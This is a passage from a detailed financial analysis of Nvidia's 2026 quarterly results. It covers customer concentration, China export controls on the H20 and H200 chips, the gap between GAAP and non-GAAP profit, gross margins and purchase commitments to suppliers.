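In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, two customers each accounted for more than 10% of revenue, at 16% and 14%. The third largest must have been below 10%, so the top three made up less than 40%. The top three's share rose by at least 14 percentage points over the following year.

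These are direct customers, which buy from Nvidia itself. Some run the equipment in their own data centers. Others are distributors, system integrators or server makers, which turn Nvidia's parts into finished machines and resell them. Nvidia calls the buyers they supply indirect customers, which include cloud providers, AI developers, enterprises and public bodies.

Direct customers' shares of revenue can make final demand look either more or less concentrated than it is. Suppose a server maker buys $10 billion of GPUs and builds racks for a cloud company, a bank and a university. Nvidia records one direct customer, although three organizations will use the chips. If the cloud company also orders $10 billion of racks from a second server maker and buys $5 billion of GPUs directly from Nvidia, Nvidia records three direct customers, although most of the equipment is going to one company.

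Nvidia's filing implies that its three largest customers are all headquartered in the United States. Each bought more than the $12.0 billion total for customers headquartered in Taiwan, home to many of the manufacturers that assemble AI servers. The totals for China and for all other countries were much lower than Taiwan's. The three could be cloud companies that buy directly, American server makers such as Dell, or a mix of both.

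### Who was behind the orders?

Nvidia gives much less detail about indirect customers. It has to estimate their purchases from order information, product specifications and its own sales data. It discloses that some of them each represent 10% or more of its revenue, but not how many or their exact shares.

So the final buyers are concentrated too. By Huang's count, five or six hyperscale companies brought in 46% of Nvidia's total revenue, including edge products, and the August reclassification raised hyperscale's share to 53%. ACIE revenue comes from many more customers, which gives Kress's word "diverse" some basis. But if two or three hyperscalers delayed their data centers, it would still affect Nvidia far more than losing hundreds of smaller customers.

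Nvidia also estimated that "one AI research and deployment company," a layer below the indirect customers, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. The company rents computing from several cloud providers, which order GPUs to serve it, so it might never buy one itself. Nvidia didn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in the same words.

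Nvidia didn't define "meaningful" either, and the estimate can't be added to the other shares because they may overlap. If the AI company rents from a hyperscaler that buys through a server maker, the same GPUs count toward the server maker's share as a direct customer, the hyperscaler's share as an indirect one, and the AI company's contribution. The disclosure also points to a risk that isn't visible in the other figures. Several clouds that look like separate customers may depend on the same tenant, and all of them would have less reason to order if it ran short of money.

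In Nvidia's second-quarter release in August, Huang suggested that this dependence had once been greater. "This time last year, one lab alone was driving the buildout," he said, whereas several leading laboratories were now expanding in parallel. Anthropic is the clearest example. In May he said Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing had been "largely zero until just recently", and that Nvidia was helping Anthropic secure capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Nvidia nevertheless repeated the remark about a single AI research company in its August 10-Q.

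### Did the concentration last?

| Quarter | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 FY26 | 16%, 14% | 30% |
| Q2 FY26 | 23%, 16% | 39% |
| Q1 FY27 | 21%, 17%, 16% | 54% |
| Q2 FY27 | 16% | 16% |
| Q3 FY27 | 14%, 11%, 11% | 36% |

One direct customer had already accounted for 22% of revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Q1 FY27 was unusual because three customers were so large at once.

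Much of the drop to a single customer in the second quarter comes from the 10% threshold. Nvidia also disclosed that three direct customers made up 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue for the half-year, or about $78 billion. If they were the same three that bought $44 billion in the first quarter, they bought roughly $34 billion in the second, about 35% of revenue, and two of them fell below 10%.

One of those two was the largest customer of the first quarter. It can't have been the 16% customer of the second quarter, because its half-year share would then have been about 18%, more than any customer's actual share. So it must have bought less than $9.7 billion in the second quarter, down from about $17 billion in the first.

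Hyperscale and ACIE revenue both grew in the second quarter, so the fall probably doesn't reflect a sharp cut in demand. Sales to customers based in Taiwan more than doubled, from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while sales to US-based customers fell by $3.7 billion. Most likely, some final buyers began to order through Taiwanese manufacturers instead of American companies, or stopped buying directly. If so, the direct customers' shares changed mainly because the route from Nvidia to the data center changed.

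*Nvidia: Who buys its data centre equipment?*, from the news site Libnanews (2026), reported that three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of sales in the third quarter. Direct sales were therefore less concentrated than in the spring, although Nvidia didn't identify these customers either. Concern about the final buyers persisted. After the August results, Morgan Stanley called Nvidia's business "balance sheet-as-a-service". Thurrott's *Nvidia Revenues Jump 106 Percent to $96.2 Billion* attributes this description to Nvidia's reliance on a few big customers, some of which it helps to fund.

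### Who owed Nvidia money

Nvidia's receivables, the money customers owe for products they have already received, were $40.7 billion at the end of the first quarter. Three direct customers owed 30%, 18% and 16% of that, a total of $26 billion. The largest owed about $12 billion. In January the top three had owed 25%, 18% and 13% of receivables.

Nvidia doesn't disclose whether these were the same three companies that led its sales. A customer's share of receivables can be higher than its share of revenue if it has longer to pay or if its deliveries arrive late in the quarter. Nvidia was more exposed to the risk that these customers wouldn't pay than it had been three months earlier. A direct customer's finances matter even when it is a middleman, because a server maker generally owes Nvidia the money whether or not its own customer has paid.

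Customers took an average of 45 days to pay. Kress attributed that to favorable timing of collections and expected the figure to return to the mid-50s. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated that it rose to 60 days in the second quarter, with receivables at $63 billion, and argued that Nvidia was funding buyers' purchases by giving them more time to pay. Nvidia confirmed that it had extended payment terms on large agreements running over several quarters, but said those customers had investment-grade credit ratings, meaning that rating agencies consider them relatively unlikely to default.

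## Why did Nvidia forecast no data center chip sales to China?

Nvidia's $91 billion forecast for the second quarter assumed no revenue from data center compute products in China. The company needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to sell them there. By May 2026, the US had granted licenses for an older chip, the H200, but China hadn't let customers import it. Nvidia had made the same assumption in February, and its experience with an earlier chip, the H20, supported it. The assumption covered only compute, so the forecast could still include networking equipment and gaming chips for Chinese buyers.

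### The H20 and the $4.5 billion charge

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in August 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia designed less powerful products that it could still sell there, including the H20, a Hopper-generation data center GPU that the Biden administration allowed.

According to Nvidia (2025), the Trump administration told the company on April 9, 2025, that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, matters for inference because generating each token takes another pass through the model. Huang said on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company couldn't reduce the Hopper design any further to comply.

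The government gave no grace period. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier in the quarter but couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. Nobody outside China wanted the chip, so Nvidia had to take the $4.5 billion charge, part of which was for supplies meant for orders due in later quarters. The charge was smaller than Nvidia had expected because it was able to reuse some of the materials.

Nvidia also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. Without the restriction, the H20 would have brought in about 15% of the company's revenue in each of the two quarters.

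In August 2025 the US government began to license some H20 sales. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but they didn't publish a regulation requiring it. The licenses led to very few sales. VectorShift puts H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025 at about $50 million, roughly 1% of H20 sales in the quarter of the ban. China's government publicly questioned whether the chip had built-in vulnerabilities, and Nvidia denied that it did.

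### Licenses for the H200

The H200 is also a Hopper chip but is much more capable than the H20. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports couldn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

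A US import tariff applied to these sales to China because the chips had to enter the United States for testing. They owed a 25% tariff before they could go on to the customer. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*, this route allows the government to collect its share legally.

The tariff could make the sales much less profitable. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25, in line with the company's average gross margin. A 25% tariff on the full price would add $25 in costs and cut the margin from 75% to 50%, unless the customer paid more. Nvidia warned in its 10-Q that it might not be able to pass the tariff on to customers. It didn't disclose the H200's margin.

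The first licenses, in February 2026, covered small amounts for specific customers. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to a Reuters report cited by Engadget, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any.

### Beijing's resistance

China's position changed several times. In January, Chinese officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Bloomberg reported the same month that officials had told Alibaba and other large companies they could prepare orders. By May, the approved buyers had pulled back after new government guidance.

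One reason was that Beijing was supporting domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* describes. Officials had considered making companies buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips. The other reason was that Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips sent through the United States could contain hidden vulnerabilities, so the inspection that Washington required made the H200 harder to sell in China.

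Nvidia also warned of a Chinese plan that endorses new efficiency standards for data center chips. Beijing could apply them in a way that kept Nvidia out even if the United States dropped its controls.

Shortly before the May results, Huang flew to Beijing with Trump for a summit with President Xi Jinping. The trip didn't give Nvidia enough confidence to change its forecast. On May 20 Kress told analysts that the company had no revenue from the H200 licenses and didn't know whether China would allow any imports. If China did allow them, the sales would be in addition to the $91 billion.

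### Growth without the H20

The H20 sales in the year-earlier quarter make Nvidia's yearly growth look slower than it was in the markets the company could still serve.

| | Q1 FY26 | Q1 FY26 without the H20 | Q1 FY27 | Reported growth | Growth without the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center compute | $34.2 billion | $29.6 billion | $60.4 billion | +77% | +104% |
| All data center | $39.1 billion | $34.5 billion | $75.2 billion | +92% | +118% |
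| All revenue | $44.1 billion | $39.5 billion | $81.6 billion | +85% | +107% |

On the May call, Reitzes said data center growth outside China was about 120%, close to the 118% in the table. But the table's figure subtracts only H20 sales, so it still includes any other data center sales to Chinese customers in both quarters.

Nvidia's reported revenue growth rose from 85% in the first quarter to 106% in the second, but growth without the H20 was already 107% in the first quarter. If the second quarter of fiscal 2026 contained little H20 revenue, as Nvidia had forecast, growth in the rest of the business was almost unchanged.

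### $4.55 billion from Chinese customers

Nvidia shipped no Hopper data center products to China in the quarter. It still reported $4.55 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong, because its regional figures cover all products and are based on where the direct customer is headquartered.

| Customer's headquarters | Q1 FY27 | Q1 FY26 | Change | Share of Q1 FY27 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion | $25.7 billion | +148% | 78% |
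| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $7.6 billion | +57% | 15% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion | $9.7 billion | −53% | 6% |
| Other | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion | +21% | 2% |

Nvidia could still ship products to China that the controls didn't cover, such as gaming and workstation GPUs. Some of the $4.55 billion may also have come from chips that Chinese computer makers put in PCs and sold abroad. The company doesn't break the figure down by product or say how much stayed in China.

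Revenue from these customers fell by $5.1 billion over the year, and lost H20 sales could account for up to $4.6 billion of that. If every H20 buyer had its headquarters in China, Nvidia's other sales to Chinese customers fell by about 10%.

Regional figures can differ greatly depending on whether revenue is counted by billing location or by customer headquarters. In May 2025 Kress said Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of the revenue Nvidia had billed that quarter, or almost $9 billion, because many large customers handled their invoices there. Counted by headquarters, the whole "Other" row, which includes Singapore, was only $1.1 billion in the same quarter.

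### A $50 billion market

In May 2025 Kress said Nvidia expected China's market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion, which Huang later described as an annual opportunity. The estimate covers what Chinese customers might spend with all suppliers, so Nvidia's own sales would be lower. In early 2025 Nvidia had H20 orders of about $15 billion over two quarters, a rate of $30 billion a year. Even the full $50 billion would be about a sixth of Nvidia's annual data center revenue at the Q1 FY27 pace.

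Nvidia used the estimate to argue against export controls. Huang said half of the world's AI researchers were in China and the country would develop AI with or without American chips. In his view, the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition at home and make them stronger abroad. If developers get used to Chinese hardware, they will write software for it, which makes it more attractive to customers in other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, made a similar argument in January 2026, saying controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

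The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China because of their possible military uses. Democrats in Congress called Trump's reversal a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy. These critics care more about the computing power China gains immediately than about whose software its developers use later.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. If they can do so soon, the controls cost American companies sales and deny China little; otherwise, every H200 gives China computing power it would lack without it. Chinese companies tried to order the H200, which suggests that domestic chips weren't yet an adequate substitute. But Beijing was willing to hold those orders back, so Nvidia can't assume that the $50 billion market would open if Washington lifted its controls.

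### First deliveries, then a halt

Sales stayed negligible into the summer. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

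Nvidia's third quarter, which ended on October 25, included $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China, about 2% of revenue. Nvidia had again assumed no data center compute revenue from China when it forecast $108 billion for that quarter. Revenue beat the midpoint of the forecast by $7.8 billion, and the sales to China accounted for nearly a third of that.

On November 17 Kress, who was then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped these shipments, but she didn't give a reason. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Chinese import policy may also have been a reason. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Those chips can't all have been part of the $2.4 billion, because that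 would mean a price of only $4,000 each, far too low for a data center GPU.

Nvidia left China out of its fourth-quarter forecast as well. It had also asked to sell Blackwell chips there, but the Trump administration didn't approve the request, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

A new US rule could matter more than the end of H200 sales. On November 16 the government restricted exports of advanced chips to foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress said the rule wouldn't reduce total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If Jefferies is roughly right, Nvidia's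 forecasts had included substantial demand from Chinese companies that rented its chips abroad.

### The smuggling inquiry

US investigators also suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, diverted restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

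The inquiry drew far more attention in November 2026, when Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he doesn't believe she was a spy. The board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, after Trump intervened.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had not knowingly broken export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he traced the problem to "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia's regional figures don't show how many chips reached China this way, because they cover only the first sale.

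The Justice Department and Nvidia were both still investigating in early December. Congress was considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls on chip exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify before the same Senate committee on December 17, according to ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'*.

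## How profitable was the quarter apart from gains on investments?

Nvidia's operating income was $53.5 billion, about 66% of revenue. Net income was $45.5 billion without the gains on its shareholdings, compared with $58.3 billion under GAAP. The H20 charge had reduced profit in the same quarter a year earlier. Excluding both the gains and that charge, net income roughly doubled from a year earlier, while revenue grew 85%.

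### From revenue to net income

| | Q1 FY27 | Share of revenue | Q1 FY26 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81.6 billion | 100% | $44.1 billion | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | $20.5 billion | 25.1% | $17.4 billion | 39.5% |
| Gross profit | $61.2 billion | 74.9% | $26.7 billion | 60.5% |
| Research and development | $6.3 billion | 7.7% | $4.0 billion | 9.1% |
| Sales, general and administrative | $1.3 billion | 1.6% | $1.0 billion | 2.4% |
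| Operating income | $53.5 billion | 65.6% | $21.6 billion | 49.1% |
| Interest and investments, net | $16.4 billion | 20.1% | $0.3 billion | 0.6% |
| Income tax | $11.6 billion | 14.2% | $3.1 billion | 7.1% |
| Net income | $58.3 billion | 71.5% | $18.8 billion | 42.6% |

Cost of revenue is Nvidia's largest expense. It covers making and shipping products, write-downs of inventory that Nvidia doesn't expect to sell, expected warranty claims and tariffs. It rose only 18% from a year earlier, mostly because the earlier figure included the $4.5 billion H20 charge. Excluding that charge, it grew 59%, still much more slowly than revenue.

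Operating expenses, the costs of running the company that don't belong to any particular unit sold, fell from 11.4% of revenue to 9.3%.

Apart from selling chips, Nvidia earned $540 million in interest on its cash and bonds and paid $102 million in interest on its debt. It had another $15.9 billion in other income, nearly all from gains on shares. These items brought income before tax to $69.9 billion, and tax was 16.6% of that. The US federal rate is 21%, and Nvidia attributes the difference mainly to a deduction for certain foreign-derived income, lower tax rates in some other countries, the research tax credit and stock-based pay.

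### Gains on shares that Nvidia still owned

US accounting rules generally require a company to revalue the listed shares it owns at the market price every quarter and to count the change as profit or loss. If a company buys shares for $2 billion and they are worth $3 billion at the end of the quarter, it reports a $1 billion profit even though it has sold nothing. If their value falls back to $2 billion the next quarter, it reports a $1 billion loss. Nvidia had $13.4 billion of these unrealized gains in Q1 FY27, compared with a loss of $0.2 billion a year earlier.

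Another $2.6 billion in gains came from investments in private companies, whose shares have no market price. Nvidia normally carries these investments at what it paid and raises the value when there is a comparable transaction, such as another investor buying similar shares in the same company at a higher price. Nvidia can therefore record a gain all at once, long after the private company's business has improved.

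The gains made Nvidia's shareholders better off, at least on paper. But the company couldn't have turned most of its listed holdings into cash at the end of April, because short-term restrictions on selling covered $27.4 billion of the $39.1 billion they were worth. Their value could also drop quickly. Nvidia estimates that a 10% fall in their price would cost it $3.9 billion, about half of its operating expenses for the quarter.

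Investment gains made up 23% of income before tax and distorted the growth rates even more. Income before tax rose by $19.5 billion from the previous quarter. Operations contributed $9.2 billion of that increase, and larger investment gains contributed $10.4 billion. As a result, GAAP net income grew 36% in three months, twice as fast as adjusted net income.

In the second quarter, investment gains had the opposite effect on growth. Operating income rose 19%, but GAAP net income grew only 2% because the gains had halved to $7.8 billion. By the third quarter the gains made little difference, and Nvidia reported earnings of $2.70 a share under GAAP and $2.68 adjusted. Over the three quarters, GAAP net income grew by 36%, 2% and 9%, while operating income grew by 21%, 19% and 22%.

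### From $58.3 billion to $45.5 billion

In its May release, Nvidia listed the adjustments that lead from GAAP to non-GAAP net income:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| GAAP net income | $58,321 million |
| Remove gains on shareholdings | −$15,936 million |
| Add back acquisition-related costs | +$219 million |
| Add back other small items | +$54 million |
| Remove the tax on these adjustments | +$2,890 million |
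| Non-GAAP net income | $45,548 million |

The adjustments before tax come to $15.7 billion. The $2.9 billion is added because GAAP tax expense includes tax on the gains, which has to be removed along with them. Subtracting the $15.9 billion from net income without adjusting for tax would give $42.4 billion, which is about $3 billion too low.

Acquisition-related costs are mostly the gradual write-off of technology and other intangible assets that Nvidia got by buying companies. Excluding them is more debatable than excluding the investment gains, since Nvidia paid for those assets and uses them in its business. But they came to only $219 million, and GAAP and non-GAAP operating income differed by less than half a percent, so either gives a fair picture of the quarter's operations.

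### Counting stock as pay

That small difference is new. When Nvidia first published the previous quarter's results, non-GAAP operating income was $1.8 billion higher than GAAP operating income, and stock-based pay accounted for $1.6 billion of the gap.

Stock-based pay creates new shares, which reduce existing shareholders' portion of the company, and employees would presumably want more cash if they didn't get the shares. Companies that leave this pay out of their adjusted figures, as Nvidia did until January, often argue that no cash leaves the business. When Nvidia announced in February that it would start including it, the company described stock as a "foundational component" of how it pays people, which is a good reason to treat it as an ordinary cost.

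Stock-based pay came to $1.9 billion in Q1 FY27. Research staff accounted for $1.5 billion, sales and administrative staff for $0.4 billion, and manufacturing staff for $68 million. The change therefore affects operating expenses much more than gross margin.

Nvidia's non-GAAP figures for fiscal 2027 count stock-based pay as an expense, but those it originally published for fiscal 2026 don't, so the two can't be compared directly. On the same basis, non-GAAP operating expenses rose 12% from the fourth quarter to the first. Comparing the $5.1 billion in the February release with the $7.4 billion in the May release would give a 46% increase. Similarly, the $117.0 billion of non-GAAP net income published for fiscal 2026 leaves out $6.4 billion of stock-based pay, so it can't be compared with a total for fiscal 2027 until someone restates it.

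For the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, the change added $1.6 billion of cost before tax but lowered non-GAAP net income by only $0.6 billion, probably because of a tax benefit. Nvidia's accounts record shares at their value on the day the company grants them, while the tax deduction generally depends on their value when employees receive them, often years later. Shares that employees received in Q1 FY27 had been worth an average of $48 when Nvidia granted them, while the company paid about $187 a share for its buybacks that quarter. The old non-GAAP figures apparently left out both the cost and this tax benefit, and the new ones include them.

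Nvidia's stock-based pay expense will probably keep rising. The company granted 44 million shares in the quarter at an average value of $182 each, and it had $20.8 billion of stock-based pay still to expense over the coming years.

### How much did margins really improve?

Reported gross margin rose 14.4 percentage points over the year, from 60.5% to 74.9%. Without the H20 charge, the earlier quarter's gross profit would have been $31.2 billion on revenue of $44.1 billion, a margin of about 70.7%. The charge therefore accounts for about 10 points of the increase, leaving a little over 4.

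| | Q1 FY26 reported | Q1 FY26 without the charge | Q1 FY27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 60.5% | 70.7% | 74.9% |
| Operating expenses, share of revenue | 11.4% | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Operating margin | 49.1% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Operating income | $21.6 billion | $26.1 billion | $53.5 billion |

Without the charge, operating income grew about 105% rather than the reported 147%, still faster than revenue. Operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue) rose 6.3 percentage points. Two thirds of that came from the higher gross margin, and the rest from operating expenses growing more slowly than revenue.

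Nvidia's non-GAAP figures don't correct for the charge, so the 139% growth in adjusted net income is also inflated. If the charge reduced tax at that quarter's adjusted rate of about 14%, net income without it would have been about $23 billion and growth just under 100%.

Lower warranty provisions accounted for about 1.6 points of the 4-point improvement in gross margin. Nvidia set aside $870 million for warranty claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, or 2.0% of revenue, and $330 million a year later, or 0.4%. Blackwell was newer in the earlier quarter, and a company may expect more faults in complicated machines it has just begun to ship.

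Gross margin had been this high before, at 75.0% for the whole of fiscal 2025, so the past year's increase was largely a recovery. In May 2025 Nvidia forecast a margin of about 72% for the following quarter and said it was working toward the mid-70s by late in the year. It reached that level in the quarter that ended in January 2026 and stayed there in Q1 FY27, while revenue grew another 20%.

### Why the margin stayed near 75%

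Nvidia attributed the flat gross margin to Blackwell still making up most of its revenue. The company sold more of much the same products as in the previous quarter, without having to cut prices noticeably. The gross margin on the additional $13.5 billion of revenue was 74.6%, almost the same as on the rest.

A margin this high requires prices well above the cost of production. Nvidia's customers were short of computing capacity, and many had built their software around its chips. A late delivery could cost them more than a somewhat higher price. Nvidia also says its pricing generally doesn't move with short-term changes in its costs, which protects the margin when costs are stable or falling.

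Selling complete racks also lets Nvidia earn a profit on the processors, switches and cables that a customer buying only GPUs would have to get elsewhere. Nvidia doesn't publish margins by product, but its two reporting segments give some idea of where its profit comes from. Compute & Networking had an operating margin of 72% in the quarter, against 42% for Graphics. Both figures are somewhat too high because they leave out stock-based pay and some central costs, and they depend on how Nvidia divides shared expenses between the segments.

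Scale seems to affect operating margin more than gross margin. To make twice as many GPUs, Nvidia has to buy roughly twice as many wafers and memory chips from outside manufacturers, but designing a GPU costs about the same whether it sells a hundred thousand or a million. Its operating expenses rose by $0.8 billion from the previous quarter, while its gross profit rose by $10.1 billion.

### What could push it down

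The main danger is that costs rise faster than prices. At a 75% gross margin, a product that sells for $100 costs Nvidia $25. If that cost rises by 10% and the price stays the same, the margin falls by 2.5 points. Nvidia spends heavily on memory because every data center GPU needs a lot of it, and memory prices were already rising in the spring.

New products are another risk, and the Vera Rubin architecture was due next. Early production usually yields fewer working units, and complicated systems can need expensive changes after the first deliveries. Nvidia warned in its 10-Q that introducing a new architecture could raise material and warranty costs and lead to more write-downs.

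Nvidia took a large loss on the H20 when a whole market closed, but it can also have write-downs when it misjudges demand. It has to order many parts long before it sells the finished product, sometimes more than 12 months ahead, and it can't cancel all of those orders. When it expects to be left with unsold stock or unwanted parts, it records the loss immediately. These provisions cost $1.1 billion in Q1 FY27. Nvidia got back $0.1 billion by selling stock it had already written down and settling some orders for less than it had expected. The net effect lowered gross margin by 1.2 points, so the margin would have been about 76% without the provisions and recoveries.

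### Research takes more computing too

Research and development spending rose 58% from a year earlier to $6.3 billion. Spending on materials for developing new products rose 204%, computing and infrastructure costs rose 112%, and pay, including stock, rose 31%. Nvidia gave only percentages for these three items, so it isn't clear which added the most dollars.

Nvidia uses this computing to design chips and, like its customers, to train its own AI models and software for robots and self-driving cars. It rents much of the capacity. At the end of April it had agreed to buy $30 billion of cloud services over several years, mainly for research, with $6 billion due in the remaining three quarters of the fiscal year. That average of $2 billion a quarter is large relative to a research budget of $6.3 billion.

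Nvidia could easily afford these costs while revenue was growing by $13 billion a quarter, and total operating expenses were still growing more slowly than revenue. If sales fell, some of these costs would be harder to cut than travel or hiring, although Nvidia says it may reduce or end some of its cloud capacity.

### Margins after May

| Quarter | Gross margin | Operating expenses, share of revenue | Operating margin |
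|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 FY26 | 72.4% | 11.6% | 60.8% |
| Q3 FY26 | 73.4% | 10.2% | 63.2% |
| Q4 FY26 | 75.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Q1 FY27 | 74.9% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Q2 FY27 | 75.0% | 8.7% | 66.2% |
| Q3 FY27 | 74.8% | 7.9% | 66.9% |

In May, management still expected a full-year gross margin in the mid-70s, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Gross margin in the next two quarters was consistent with that forecast, and operating margin continued to rise.

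In August, Nvidia predicted that its gross margin would fall to 74% in the third quarter and 71.5% in the fourth, followed by 72.5% in fiscal 2028. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes the lower forecast to a sharp rise in memory prices and calls it the only blemish in the August report. Gross margin then fell by only 0.2 points in the third quarter, less than predicted, so the first shipments of Vera Rubin had little visible effect on it.

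Nvidia nevertheless kept its forecast of a much lower gross margin in the fourth quarter. In November it predicted a GAAP margin of 71% to 72%, because it was absorbing higher costs on orders it had already accepted at agreed prices. Tom's Hardware reported that Kress called that the bottom and expected 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, when new prices would take effect. She mostly avoided a question about whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with chips its customers design themselves.

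If prices stayed the same, a fall in the margin from 75% to 71.5% would mean the cost of each dollar of sales had risen 14%, from 25 cents to 28.5 cents. Nvidia's pricing policy had therefore begun to reduce its margin, at least until it could charge more. Under Nvidia's own forecast, even the new prices would not restore the margin to 75%.

Profit was still likely to grow. Nvidia forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $130 billion, up 12% from the third quarter, and operating expenses of about $11 billion. At the middle of the gross margin range, operating income would be about $82 billion, up 6% from the third quarter. Gross margin for all of fiscal 2027 would be about 74%, slightly below the first quarter's.

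## How much had Nvidia committed to buy from its suppliers?

At the end of April 2026, Nvidia had agreed to pay suppliers $119 billion for future parts, manufacturing and capacity. That was almost six times the $20.5 billion cost of the products it sold during the quarter. According to Nvidia's 10-Q, $95 billion of this was due by the end of January 2027, and the remaining $24 billion between fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2031. The company also held $25.8 billion of inventory.

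The commitments were nearly twice the $64.0 billion of liabilities on Nvidia's balance sheet. Most of the commitments don't appear there, because a company normally records a debt to a supplier only once the goods arrive. The commitments exclude Nvidia's agreements to rent cloud computing and data centers.

### Why Nvidia orders so far ahead

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's GPUs on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Processing a wafer takes months. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that a GPU can read from many of them at once.

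Advanced packaging joins the GPU and its memory into one unit, with much shorter and denser connections than a circuit board allows. The unit sits on a substrate, a base that connects it to the board. Contract manufacturers then assemble the boards into racks and add the cables, power supplies and cooling. Connecting the racks also requires optics, the lasers and fibers that carry data as light. During the quarter Nvidia announced multiyear agreements with the optics suppliers Coherent, Corning and Lumentum.

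Many of these steps have to happen in order, and Nvidia has to compete for production capacity at each one, so its orders can run more than a year ahead. A memory maker may need a new production line to fill a large order, and it has little reason to pay for one unless a customer promises to buy the output.

Nvidia has paid premiums and deposits and signed long contracts to secure supplies, and it acknowledges that this has made its products more expensive to produce. Its size also helps it secure supplies. After Nvidia reported results in November 2025, Huang said suppliers could "take it to the bank" when the company made a long-term commitment, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects ‘AI Bubble’ After Record Q3 Results*.

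### The $145 billion of "total supply"

On the May call, Kress gave a larger figure, saying Nvidia had increased its total supply to $145 billion, "inclusive of inventory, purchase commitments, and prepaids". Prepaids are payments Nvidia has made for parts or capacity it hasn't yet received.

The $119.0 billion of commitments and $25.8 billion of inventory add up to $144.8 billion. Allowing for rounding, that leaves at most $0.7 billion for prepayments. Either the prepayments were very small or Kress's figure for commitments already included them. The second explanation fits poorly with the 10-Q, which describes the whole $119 billion as still to be paid.

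The difference can't be large. Nvidia's balance sheet had $3.9 billion of prepaid expenses and other current assets, and another $3.9 billion of other long-term assets, excluding its listed shares. Even if all of that had gone to suppliers, the total would have been less than $153 billion.

Nvidia's inventory rose by $4.4 billion, or 21%, during the quarter, but the cost of the products it sold also rose. At the quarter's rate of sales, the inventory would have lasted about 115 days, almost the same as in January.

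| Inventory | Apr 26, 2026 | Jan 25, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $6.6 billion | $3.8 billion | +75% |
| Work in process | $9.9 billion | $8.8 billion | +13% |
| Finished goods | $9.2 billion | $8.8 billion | +5% |
| Total | $25.8 billion | $21.4 billion | +21% |

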